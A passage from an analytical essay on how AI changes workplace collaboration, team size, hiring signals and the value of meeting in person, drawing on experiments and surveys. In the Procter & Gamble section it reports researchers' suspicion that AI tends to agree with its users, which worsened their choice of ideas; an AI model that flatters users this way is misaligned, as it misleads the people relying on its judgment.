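Participants might not behave as they predicted, since the median participant spent only 37 seconds on each case. Chow and colleagues also recruited only people who used AI at work at least a few times a week and didn't distrust it, and they may be quicker than others to do without a colleague. Junior staff scored about half a point lower than managers, which would be worrying if the difference is real, since juniors have the most to learn, but the sample included only 21 managers.

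Chow and colleagues also review other research, with mixed findings. In a survey of service employees in China, those who worked more with AI sought less help, and early evidence suggests that students with access to AI ask their classmates and teachers for help less. But one set of studies linked frequent use of AI at work to loneliness and insomnia, and also to a stronger wish for company, which led people to help their colleagues more. If these findings hold, AI could make people ask for help less often but be more willing to give it.

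### Reports from inside an AI company

Anthropic's engineers started using capable AI at work earlier than almost anyone, so their experience is useful evidence. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, reports that the company surveyed 132 of them, conducted 53 detailed interviews and studied records of how they used its coding tool. Some engineers now ask Claude, the company's AI, questions they used to ask colleagues, and some report fewer chances for mentorship and collaboration. One engineer, quoted by Axios, likes working with people and finds it "sad that I 'need' them less now".

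Anthropic sells Claude, so a complaint that Claude isolates people is easier to believe than praise would be. But "some" engineers could mean a handful or most of them. The first question in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is the respondent's name, which may have made people careful about what they wrote. Respondents also had to estimate from memory how much of their work involved AI a year earlier. Without a comparison group, there is no way to separate Claude's effect from everything else that changed at the company that year.

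Edwige Sacco, who leads workforce innovation at the consulting firm KPMG, told Axios that people often go to an AI first to rehearse a conversation with a person. She hasn't seen data showing that people interact less on "the things that matter". Her point is reasonable in the case of the Anthropic engineers, since the questions they no longer ask colleagues may be mostly routine. But junior employees may use routine questions to get to know the people who will later help them with difficult ones.

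Surveys by companies that sell to employers or workers have produced much more dramatic numbers. In one by the freelance marketplace Upwork, 64% of the workers who said AI had made them more productive said they had a better relationship with AI than with their coworkers. TechRadar's *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions* describes a MyIQ survey of nearly 22,500 adults, in which 74% of regular AI users said they now ask AI what they would once have asked colleagues, and 48% said they have fewer spontaneous conversations. But Brafton's *Is AI Making Marketing More Human*, a marketing agency's summary of a workplace survey, reports that 85% of the heaviest AI users have formed meaningful relationships at work, compared with 70% of late adopters.

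These surveys are weak evidence, and a bigger sample wouldn't help. Asking regular AI users whether they now take their questions to AI leaves out everyone who tried it and went back to colleagues. People are also bad at remembering how many chats they had a year ago, and they are more likely to blame AI for a change if the question mentions it. Brafton's figures compare different people, so any differences may arise because the heaviest users work at more prosperous firms or hold more interesting jobs. The companies also want publicity, and a startling number is more likely to get it.

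### Why the results conflict

The two studies appear to conflict partly because they measured different things. Chow and colleagues asked whether someone who uses AI would go to a colleague, while the European experiment measured connections, which also grow when colleagues come to the person using AI. A support engineer with an AI assistant could ask fewer questions and still become better connected, so both findings could hold at the same firm.

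The kind of AI probably matters too. The assistant at the European firm had information about the firm, while a general chatbot gives everyone the same public knowledge and so makes nobody a better source than anyone else. Chow and colleagues tested whether this distinction affects how much people seek help. Half of their AI cases had a general assistant and half had one with access to the company's documents and messages, and help-seeking differed by only 0.03 points. Firm-specific knowledge may therefore do little to stop people from asking colleagues, yet still make them more useful to others. However, the participants only imagined the assistant, and they might respond differently after using one with access to their firm's information.

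Stated intentions also miss some of what makes people ask for help. At the online retailer that Emanuel and colleagues studied, engineers who sat with their teams asked many more follow-up questions than those whose teams were split between buildings. In the hypothetical cases with AI, people who worked in an office were no more or less inclined to look for help than people who worked from home. Location may matter less to office workers in general than it did to those engineers, but it seems more likely that people can't predict how much easier it is to ask someone who is sitting next to them.

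Time may also explain some of the difference. When a tool is new, people talk about it and ask the staff who have it how it works. Dillon and colleagues saw a possible sign of this. Workers with Copilot attended more large meetings, mainly in the first month, and the researchers suspect these were training sessions. At the European firm, the novelty may or may not have worn off after three months. Mentoring can also take more than six months to decline, since people keep helping those they already know.

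Dillon and colleagues' experiment is also the oldest. It tested the AI of 2023 and 2024, which could summarise a meeting but couldn't do a day's work by itself. Today's agents can, and some people may not need a teammate. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it.

### Contact in general and meeting in person

None of these studies counted in-person meetings. Dillon and colleagues measured time in video meetings, which excludes conversations in a corridor. The European experiment measured who was connected with whom, including people who only write to each other. Chow and colleagues asked whether participants would seek a colleague's feedback, which could be in person or by message. The MyIQ question about spontaneous conversations comes closest, but it has all the weaknesses of its survey.

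If people mostly used to message colleagues with the questions they now ask AI, they might still meet in person as often as before, just as the chatbot saves the sales engineer phone calls but no visits. But if people go to each other's desks to ask small questions, they would also lose some of the longer conversations that follow. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because talking in person and writing online went together for the retailer's engineers.

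The result on brainstorming is more worrying for in-person meetings than its size suggests. In Chow and colleagues' study, brainstorming was among the kinds of task for which using AI lowered help-seeking the most. It is also one of the few activities for which a randomized experiment, Brucks and Levav's study of pairs, has shown that people do better in the same room than on a video call. AI could therefore remove some of the conversations that gain the most from happening face to face, while scheduled meetings, which are harder to cancel, continue.

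Researchers could settle much of this by giving AI to a random half of a firm's teams and recording where people are. Atkin and colleagues used phone locations to count encounters in Silicon Valley, and an employer could do something similar with door passes, if its staff agreed. If messages fell but encounters did not, that would mean AI was replacing calls and emails.

### A trial that could separate the mechanisms

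*Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration* (De Stefano and Oseguera, 2026) is a trial, registered in June, that records what people ask each other. The researchers planned to hire 330 freelancers through Upwork to produce a real piece of work, 110 alone and 220 in pairs, and to give AI to half of each group. Every freelancer can consult a supervisor, who has information about the firm that they need. The researchers log all messages and AI use. They planned for the work to run from late July to the end of November 2026 and for the trial to end in February 2027.

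The trial records how often people consult their teammate and the supervisor, when they do it, and what they talk about. If AI mainly answers questions that a colleague would have answered, pairs with AI should consult each other less, and the routine questions should disappear first. The supervisor knows things that no one else does, so if freelancers with AI also consult her less, either the AI has somehow made up for that knowledge, or people have lost the habit of asking and the work suffers. Independent raters will judge how well each piece of work uses the firm's information, which should help distinguish these explanations.

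If AI instead frees time for collaboration, pairs with AI should talk at least as much as pairs without it, and spend more of that time on difficult problems. Only a rise in the number of difficult conversations would favour this explanation, because their share can also rise when AI only removes routine ones. Suppose a pair without AI has ten exchanges, six routine and four difficult. If AI removes four of the routine ones, the difficult share rises from 40% to 67%, but the pair still has four difficult exchanges.

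The trial also varies what the bonus depends on. Some pairs earn it for the quality of their work, as rated by experts, and others for how teammates rate each other. If AI reduces consultation only in the expert-rated pairs, the conversations they dropped were probably for the sake of the work, while the relationship itself gave the other pairs a reason to keep asking.

A result of "no difference" would be hard to interpret. The trial can reliably detect an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations on collaboration, but the average drop that Chow and colleagues found was at most about a third of a standard deviation, based on the spread of answers in their pilot. The trial could easily miss a real effect of that size. The freelancers also work through an online platform with someone they have just met, so they lack the source of many of the benefits of asking a colleague. They have no office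 to go to, no shared history, and little reason to expect that a favour today will bring one next year.

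## When one person with AI does a team's work

A third of the freelancers in De Stefano and Oseguera's trial work alone. If AI lets one person do a job that used to take several, the conversations the group would have had about it disappear, whether in person, by phone or by email. That could reduce meetings far more than a chatbot that answers occasional questions.

### How links grow with the size of a team

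A team of *n* people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Each person can pair with n − 1 others, and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. Three people form 3 pairs, and ten form 45.

Suppose each pair of people on a team has to talk for a quarter of an hour a week. A team of ten then spends a combined 22.5 hours a week talking to each other, and a team of three spends 1.5. If AI lets three people do the work of ten, it saves 21 hours of talking a week, about half of one full-time job.

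Few teams use every link, though. If one of the ten is a leader and the others deal only with that leader, the team has nine links, which take 4.5 hours a week. Shrinking to a leader and two others then saves 3.5 hours a week instead of 21. So the formula gives the most coordination a team could need, and managers and written plans exist partly to keep the real amount well below it.

People put up with the drawbacks of teamwork because a team knows more than one person does. *The Cybernetic Teammate* cites the economist Benjamin Jones, who explains why researchers increasingly work in teams by a "burden of knowledge". As knowledge accumulates, each person specialises more narrowly, so it takes more people to cover a problem. An AI that knows the other specialisms would remove one of the main reasons for having a team.

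### The Procter & Gamble experiment

*The Cybernetic Teammate* tested that idea in an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. The version published in *Organization Science* covers 791 professionals, 776 of whom provided complete data. Participants spent a day in an online workshop developing a proposal for a real problem in their own part of the business, such as baby care or razors. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with a partner, and with or without an AI tool that ran on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, because that is how the company usually starts new products. Expert evaluators who didn't know how anyone had worked scored the proposals from 1 to 10.

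The researchers report average quality in standard deviations above the average for people who worked alone without AI. A quarter of a standard deviation is about a 6% improvement.

| | Alone | In a pair | What the partner adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality without AI | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Average quality with AI | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Share in the top tenth without AI | 5.8% | 9.5% | 3.7 points |
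| Share in the top tenth with AI | 7.7% | 15.0% | 7.3 points |

AI substituted for a partner in average proposal quality, since the partner added almost nothing once both people had AI. It looks more like a complement for producing the best proposals, where the partner added about twice as much with AI as without. That result is less certain because the gap between pairs and individuals with AI falls just short of statistical significance.

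A pair also uses two people's days. If 100 people work alone with AI, they write 100 proposals, and between seven and eight reach the top tenth. If the same 100 people work in pairs, they write 50 proposals, and again between seven and eight reach the top tenth. So a firm that only wants excellent ideas gets about as many either way, but has to read twice as many proposals to find them when people work alone.

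People with AI did worse at choosing between ideas. Everyone came up with five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. The researchers suspect that AI tends to agree with its users, whereas a colleague may object.

AI also narrowed the gap between specialisms. Among people working alone without AI, those in research and development proposed more technical ideas, and those in commercial roles proposed more market-oriented ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals looked much the same. Pairs without AI tended towards either technical or commercial proposals, which the researchers attributed to one partner having more influence. But the tendency was slight. These pairs' proposals scored 0.564 on a measure where a perfectly even spread scores 0.556, and elsewhere the researchers describe them as balanced.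 It is therefore hard to tell how well working with a human partner narrowed the gap.

AI also partly replaced experience. For employees who rarely work on new products, an equally inexperienced partner made almost no difference to their proposals (0.02), while working alone with AI improved them by 0.32. Pairs with at least one experienced member had about the same gain over experienced people working alone.

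Proposals written with AI were about 900 words long, versus about 400 without it, and evaluators may have been impressed by the length. The researchers found no link between length and score among people without AI, but those proposals were mostly short. Better evidence against the length explanation is that AI had already improved the five initial ideas before anyone wrote one up.

The experiment is less informative about coordination. A pair has only one link between people, so the experiment can't show what happens when a team of ten shrinks to three. Managers at the company had complained that it was hard to find a time for both departments to meet, and the researchers solved that problem by scheduling the workshop. The work ended after a day, so nobody had to persuade a factory to make the product or settle who was responsible if it failed.

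The partners also barely knew each other and worked over Microsoft Teams, which is normal at the company. So AI replaced most of what a near-stranger contributes on a video call. A colleague of ten years in the same room might add much more than 0.24, and AI might replace less of it. But today's AI agents can do far more than GPT-4 could.

### A few people and many agents

Two mathematics projects in 2026 lasted longer and used much better AI. The first was about Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete version that a computer can check, which Claude wrote in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a community effort to write one since 2024, on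 a five-year grant, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

According to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), the job took one researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. The researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents what to do first, for example to "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". People also wrote the one-line statement of the theorem. This task is small but important, because Lean can check whether a proof establishes a statement but not whether the statement is the one people care about.

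Counting one researcher leaves out many of the people who made the formalization possible. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes "a small team" starting the run, and the agents adapted 106 files from earlier projects, including Buzzard's. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, names four people who built Prove2Me, the platform the agents worked on. Peng didn't have to meet the people whose mathematics he relied on, because it was already written down.

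In their first attempts, the agents also lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Prove2Me fixed this with a shared map that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so an agent can look up what needs doing instead of asking every other agent.

This matters even more for bigger teams. In November, Anthropic's staff repeated the proof with 1,000 agents, which have 499,500 possible pairs. They used a general database instead of Prove2Me and put one agent in charge of the other 999. The agents finished in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them, but people had given them a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 smaller results from the first proof. A clear hierarchy probably also helped. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently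 when one treats another like a tool, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived equals.

The second project was the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to put the proof into Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors, four of them core, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, so this was hardly a one-person job.

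The agents' work exposed 34 significant departures from the published record that somebody had to resolve. The worst concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Axiom consulted several of the group theorists whose work the classification rests on. The Chinese article *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (虎嗅网, 2026) names Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon as collaborators on the repair, which drew on a theory Solomon developed in 1976.

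Similarly, in 1993 a reviewer's question exposed a gap in Wiles's first proof, and he spent a year closing it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor. Lean can now find such gaps in place of a reviewer. At Axiom, closing them still involved people who knew the subject, and the project gave its staff a reason to contact mathematicians they might otherwise never have spoken to.

A smaller group has done part of the same work. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that six people at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the University of Warwick in England used AI to formalize four of the classification's theorems in seven months. Earlier, 15 people had needed six years to formalize one of them. A group of six has 15 possible links between pairs of people, compared with 105 in a group of 15. When the Tsinghua system flags something as doubtful, it stops and passes the question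 to a person.

AI agents can also find new mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that mathematicians at OpenAI directed 10,000 agents that showed how the equations for fluid flow can break down.

Mathematics is nevertheless an unusually good case for replacing a team. The Lean software checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it, and any two pieces that pass the check will fit together. In most offices, people hold meetings partly because no such check exists. An advertising team can't run a program to find out whether a campaign suits the client, so its members have to argue about it.

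### Whether smaller teams meet less

If three people can do the work of ten, it is tempting to conclude that people will meet less. But that depends on what happens to the other seven. Suppose a firm has 60 people in six teams of ten. It keeps them all and takes on more projects, so it now has twenty teams of three. The new teams have far fewer links inside them but may have more to do with each other. If any two teams that deal with each other need one link, the numbers are:

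| How the 60 people work | Links inside teams | Links between teams, if each deals with two others | Links between teams, if each deals with all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six teams of ten | 270 | 6 | 15 |
| Twenty teams of three | 60 | 20 | 190 |
| Sixty people alone | 0 | 60 | 1,770 |

If the twenty teams each write software for a different client, each may need to deal with only a couple of others, and the total falls from 276 links to 80. If they build parts of one aircraft, each may have to deal with all the others, and the total falls only from 285 to 250. If everyone on the aircraft worked alone, it would rise to 1,770. A shared record like the agents' map would remove many of these links, but it helps less when the teams want different things or depend on knowledge that is hard to write down.

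The links that remain are mostly between teams, and they connect people who don't already know each other more often than links inside a team do. Microsoft employees' ties to other groups weakened when they worked from home, and chemists in different cities started more joint projects when flights between their cities got cheaper. So people in small teams might hold fewer meetings but gain more from holding each one in person.

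Firms may also keep their teams and use AI to do more. In *Building effective human-agent teams*, Anthropic describes AI as having been a "single-player" experience until recently, and expects teams of people to set strategy together while Claude carries out the work. Anthropic sells the software for this, so it has a commercial interest in that prediction. But people may want to keep working together. At Procter & Gamble, positive feelings rose most among pairs with AI, though they rose more among people working alone with AI than among pairs without it. These were reactions to a single day with a new tool.

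Statistics on firm size or the number of solo founders would not be enough to answer the question. Procter & Gamble has about 7,000 people in research and development but starts new products with very small teams, so firm size is a poor guide to how many people coordinate on a job. A one-person firm may also exist only because of AI, in which case it has not replaced a team.

Suppose a design agency has ten people and holds 20 client meetings a month, which its two partners split between them. If all ten start one-person firms using AI and divide the clients among themselves, the designers' meetings with each other mostly end. There are still 20 client meetings a month, but ten people now attend them instead of two. Eight of those people had never met a client before, and they no longer have a partner there to show them how to handle a difficult one.

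## Why AI that can imitate people may raise the value of meeting them

The ten designers who left their agency to work alone need new clients, most of whom have never heard of them. Clients used to learn something about a designer from a careful proposal, because it took skill and time to write. AI can now write careful proposals for anyone, feed people answers during a video call, or imitate a face. If people can learn less about strangers from a distance, they may gain more from meeting them in person. Most of the evidence comes from hiring, where employers judge strangers every day and websites record whom they choose.

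### A signal that only strong applicants can afford

A tailored job application is a costly signal. Suppose writing one takes a strong applicant 1 unit of time and effort and a weak applicant 5, because the weak one struggles to work out what the employer needs. The job is worth 3 units to either. A strong applicant who gets it gains 2. A weak applicant would lose 2 even if the application made the job certain, so she sends the same generic letter everywhere. An employer who hires only people with tailored applications therefore gets only strong ones, even if the letters contain no useful facts. The economist Michael Spence set out this logic in 1973, and most later work applied it to education.

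Now AI cuts the effort of tailoring an application to 0.2 for both. Sending one is worthwhile whenever the chance of getting the job is better than one in fifteen, so everyone sends one and the employer learns nothing from receiving it.

Suppose a strong hire is worth 10 to an employer, a weak one is worth 4, and half the applicants are strong. When the employer could tell from applications who was strong, it always got 10, and a reliable in-person test would have added nothing. Once it can no longer tell, a randomly chosen hire is worth 7 on average, so a reliable in-person test is worth 3.

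The employer also has to pay for the testing. Let *p* be the share of applicants who are strong and *D* the difference in value between a strong hire and a weak one. A tested applicant turns out to be weak with probability 1 − p, and the employer then does better by picking someone else at random, which gains *pD* on average. So testing one applicant is worth

p × (1 − p) × D

or 1.5 in this example. The employer needs two tests on average to find a strong applicant, which makes 3 in total. It should hold the tests only if each one costs less than 1.5.

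As with the furniture buyer who could no longer trust video calls, meeting in person has become more valuable only because the remote alternative got worse. The employer ends up with 10 minus the cost of testing, which is less than before. Strong applicants may do better or worse. If the trip to the test costs 0.5, a strong applicant who passes has spent 0.7 instead of 1, and a weak applicant who knows she would fail stays at home. But a strong applicant who lives so far away that the trip costs 4 also stays at home.

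### What happened to written applications

Employers on Freelancer.com, a website for hiring people around the world for small online jobs, seem to have relied on this kind of signal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. They used an AI model to score how closely each application addressed the job, and gave no credit for tailoring when the worker had pasted nearly the same text elsewhere.

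Before ChatGPT, on a website where workers bid $30 to $250 for jobs, an application one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote a more tailored one and were also more likely to do the job well if hired. After ChatGPT, the same extra tailoring helped only about as much as bidding $15 less, and it no longer predicted who would do the job well. When workers used the website's AI writing tool, the more tailored applications had taken them less time. The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63.

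Other things changed in those years, so Galdin and Silbert also modeled the market before ChatGPT and then removed written applications from the model. Employers who could see only prices and profiles hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, since real applications still carried some information in 2024.

Employers as a group lost nothing in that simulation because lower pay made up for weaker hires. Average pay fell by 5%, as good workers who couldn't show their ability had to compete on price. But a single employer who could still identify the good workers would gain. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers valued a worker at the 80th percentile of ability $97 more than one at the 20th.

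*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) used more than 5 million applications for web programming and online marketing jobs to study how employers on the same website reacted when it launched the writing tool in April 2023. According to the paper's November 2026 version, the link between tailoring and being contacted by the employer fell by 52%. The drop began in the first month and was bigger among employers who had hired on the site before (51%) than among the others (29%).

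Workers who wrote careful letters without the tool also benefited less from them. The link weakened by 70% for applications written with the tool and by 36% for the others. The larger drop for applications written with the tool suggests that employers could sometimes spot them. Some of the others were probably written with ChatGPT, but Cui and colleagues take the drop among them as a sign that employers trusted all applications less.

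Employers turned to workers' past ratings instead, giving them 22% more weight than before when deciding whom to contact. Ratings are harder to fake, but they may not be a good replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything visible on a worker's profile, including her reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability that tailored applications had revealed. Ratings may still show other things, such as whether she delivers on time. But they don't help newcomers, and after ChatGPT, 84% of the workers applying for the jobs in Galdin and Silbert's data had never been hired on the site.

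Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled, what they paid or how many jobs workers completed. They call this result preliminary, and their data end five months after the launch. Still, employers evidently stopped trusting the letters well before there was any evidence that their hiring had got worse.

### When AI makes a pitch more informative

AI can hide the difference between experts and everyone else, but it can also widen it. Suppose that without AI an expert's pitch scores 10 and a novice's scores 4. If AI adds 1 to the expert's score and 5 to the novice's, the gap shrinks from 6 to 2, and a little bad luck can put the novice ahead. If AI adds 5 to the expert's score and 1 to the novice's, the gap grows to 10.

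Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) model this in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* and test which case is more common. According to Columbia Business School, more than 1,100 people each wrote four job applications or start-up pitches, two in their own field and two outside it, using ChatGPT for one of each pair. More than 800 evaluators, including experienced hiring managers and investors, then judged eight submissions each. The researchers knew who the real experts were, so they could measure how accurate the evaluators' judgments were.

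ChatGPT made the pitches better but more alike, and evaluators' errors rose by 4% to 9%. Demand for costlier information, such as background checks, rose by about 6% to 9%. But when the writers came from countries where English isn't the main language, AI made the evaluators more accurate. In those countries it helped experts more than novices, presumably because the experts had struggled to express what they knew in English.

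A 52% fall in the link between tailoring and callbacks is compatible with an increase in errors of only 4% to 9%, because the two numbers measure different things. An employer can stop paying attention to letters and make only slightly worse choices if the letters were never a big part of the decision.

For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues gave 137 students in the Netherlands an hour to write a cover letter for a real entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the firms, who didn't know about the experiment, rated the ChatGPT letters more than 0.2 standard deviations higher, and the weaker applicants improved most. But the recruiters were no more interested in interviewing the people who had used it. ChatGPT improved the introductions and conclusions but not the explanation of why the student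 wanted the job, which recruiters cared about more. The students had the free version from spring 2024, and a current model that interviewed them first would probably do better.

In a second experiment, 401 other recruiters rated some of the letters. They did no better than chance at guessing which students had used ChatGPT. Recruiters who knew which students had used it gave higher marks to excellent letters written without it, and were more likely to invite those students to an interview. So good writers, but not average ones, gain from being able to prove they wrote their letters themselves. One way to prove it is to write the letter in a room with a supervisor.

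### Interviews on a screen and in a room

Interviews used to be a check on applicants' letters, but applicants can now get help from AI during the interview. Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) reports on a survey by the Institute of Student Employers, whose members recruit graduates in Britain. This year 92% of employers suspected or confirmed some misconduct by applicants, up from 85% last year and 78% the year before. Two-thirds had met at least one graduate who misused AI in an interview, and 47% reported applicants using AI to complete online tests.

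These numbers are less alarming than they look. In the institute's previous survey, 155 employers handled 1.8 million applications, or about 11,600 each (Isherwood, 2025, *Early careers recruitment in 2025*). If employers of that size caught one cheat in every 5,000 applications, about 90% of them would have a case to report. The share of employers who *often* met cheating is more useful. The institute (ISE) put it at 15% in 2025, up from 7% a year earlier.

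Chris Morrow, a Manchester recruiter, told Tech Times UK that he spots applicants who are reading out an AI's answers because they pause, fill the gap with phrases such as "That's a good question", and then become oddly formal. Nervous people do all of this too, and the pauses should get shorter as the software gets faster.

Some employers have gone back to interviewing applicants in person. Axios' *Companies embrace in-person interviews to dodge the chatbots* named Google, Cisco and McKinsey among them in 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would hold at least one round in person "to make sure the fundamentals are there." A staffing firm in Dallas estimated that 30% of its clients' requests were for in-person interviews, up from 5% a year before. Entrepreneur's *Major Companies Including Google and McKinsey Are Bringing Back In-Person Job Interviews* adds that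 some employers fly applicants in.

That is good evidence of a change at a few prominent firms but weak evidence about employers in general. The Dallas figure is one company's estimate for its own clients. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (December 2026) reported a survey by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. More than half of respondents had added an extra interview with a human, but that interview could be a video call. In ISE's 2025 survey, 30% of employers had no way of dealing with cheating. The others mostly wrote guidelines or put time limits on tests, which are cheaper than booking a room.

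### People who don't exist

Employers face impersonation as well as applicants who get secret help. UTV.ie's *Rewriting the Rules of Trust in Hiring* (2026) summarises a report by the Citi Institute, the research arm of the bank Citi, which warns that the person in a live video interview may be entirely simulated. OECD's *AI-Driven Cheating and Impersonation Prompt Return to In-Person Job Interviews* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, links impostors to fraud and stolen data.

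It is unclear how common this is. Gartner, a consultancy, predicts that a quarter of all applicant profiles will be fake by 2028, according to SHRM, an American association for personnel managers. But Gartner sells advice on such problems, and a fake profile may be only an invented CV with no synthetic face. The Irish Times' *Human resources doesn't need to be the CIA* (2026) calls the new security features and identity checks a depressing consequence of the "AI arms race" in recruitment.

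Attending an interview in person is a costly signal even if the interviewers ask no good questions. An honest applicant has to buy a train ticket, but someone running twenty invented applicants from another country would have to send an accomplice to each interview, and the accomplice might be arrested.

### Checks that don't need a meeting

Employers can get much of this information without meeting anyone. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin expects more live conversations and perhaps live tests for valuable jobs. For other jobs, she suggests that an employer could pay someone to do the first tenth of the work and then decide, or that a website could use AI to find workers who have already done similar jobs.

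A paid trial has an advantage over any interview because it tests the work itself, with whatever tools the person normally uses. If someone does the job well with AI, the employer may not care how much of it they could do alone. About half of the employers in ISE's 2025 survey had no problem with applicants using AI, mostly for letters and application forms.

A supervised test requires people to be in the same place, but it hardly involves the kind of contact that matters for the rest of the argument about meetings. The supervisor at a test centre checks a passport and makes sure that nobody has a phone. She doesn't work for the employer, and the applicant learns nothing from her and will never see her again. If AI sends more people to test centres, they will spend more time in rooms with others without building relationships there.

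AI can also do some of the judging of job applicants. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* describes an experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel in which either a human recruiter or a voice AI interviewed each of 70,000 applicants. Human recruiters made the final decision in both cases. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) found that having GPT-4 do all the screening of applicants for teaching jobs raised hiring success by about 11 percentage points.

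These results make it hard to argue that only people can judge other people. But an AI interviewer that hears only a voice is as easy to fool as a human interviewer on the telephone. It is unclear whether the AI's advantage will last once most applicants use AI in their interviews too.

AI may also make an employer's choice of applicant matter less. In the customer support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, the weakest agents gained the most from the AI tool and the best gained almost nothing. In the worked example, if AI narrows the difference between a strong hire and a weak one from 6 to 2, finding a strong applicant is worth 1 instead of 3. So if AI helps weak applicants as much at work as it helped them apply, mistaking them for strong ones does less harm. In jobs where AI raises the best people's output most, the difference grows and the test becomes more valuable.

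### When the trip is worth it

The formula from the worked example gives a rough idea of which employers should pay to see applicants. The first row below uses Galdin and Silbert's $97, as if half the workers were at the 80th percentile and half at the 20th. The other two rows use invented numbers.

| Job | Share of applicants who are suitable | Loss from picking an unsuitable one | Most that testing one applicant is worth |
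|---|---|---|---|
| Small coding job online | 50% | $97 | $24 |
| Permanent graduate job | 50% | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Remote job with access to customers' data | 99.8% | $500,000 | $1,000 |

Employers won't fly a freelancer across the world for $24, so on sites like Freelancer.com they will rely on ratings and small trials, even if both are poor. For a permanent job, a day of in-person interviews is easily worth the cost, which is consistent with the kind of firm that has brought them back. In the third row, almost every applicant is fine, and the employer only needs to keep out the rare impostor. It can pay someone near the applicant to check their passport and face, which takes ten minutes.

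These are upper limits because they assume that the test never makes a mistake and that the employer has no other information. If a supervised online test removes most of the uncertainty for $50, a trip is worth only what it adds to the online result.

Requiring a meeting also changes who can apply. Before ChatGPT, about half of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's data lived in India or Pakistan, and a third of the employers were American. An employer who insists on meeting applicants in person loses nearly all of those workers. Cowgill and colleagues' results suggest that AI had recently made it easier to identify good applicants from non-English-speaking countries. In-person interviews would help a strong graduate near the office whose cover letter no longer stands out, but they would shut out an equally strong graduate abroad.

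### Checking that someone is real and coming to trust her

Knowing who someone is and trusting her are different problems, and AI affects them differently.

An employer has to verify an employee's identity only once. After meeting a new accountant and seeing her passport, it can give her a password or security key and recognise her remotely for years. Someone else can also do the check on the employer's behalf. So the risk of impersonation makes one early meeting more valuable but adds little to the value of later ones.

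Trust comes from watching how someone behaves on many occasions. Suppose nine in ten accountants are honest and never let their employer down, while the rest do so on one occasion in four. Checking an accountant's passport leaves the chance that she is honest at 90%. That chance rises to about 92% after she behaves well on one occasion, and to over 99% after ten. The identity check still matters, because without it someone who had cheated one employer could start again under another name.

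Those ten occasions don't have to happen in person. A freelancer's ratings are a similar record, and most of the people who rely on them have never met her. But the record helps only if the occasions resemble the one that matters. A supplier who delivers ten small orders on time may still disappear with a large deposit, which is one reason people who make large deals want to know each other better than ratings allow.

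Where nobody keeps a record or the work is hard to judge, people depend more on what they see for themselves. That is probably why chemists in different cities wrote more papers together once flights got cheaper. A senior engineer who sits near a junior one sees how the junior reacts to a mistake, which finished code doesn't show.

AI could make repeated meetings more valuable if it makes people's everyday remote work a worse guide to what they know. A manager used to be able to tell from a remote colleague's emails and drafts how well she understood a project. If an AI writes them, they all look competent, just as the cover letters do, and the manager may have to talk to her to find out. The hiring studies don't test this, because each looks at a single decision about a stranger. An employer could test it by having managers rate how well their staff understand a project, some from written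 work alone and others after an in-person conversation, then checking which ratings better predict the project's outcome.

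## Where AI companies and AI users gather

Few employers know what a conversation between colleagues is worth to them, but they all choose where to put their offices, and their staff choose where to live. The extra rent, wages and house prices people pay to be in one place rather than another are a rough measure of how much they value being near each other.

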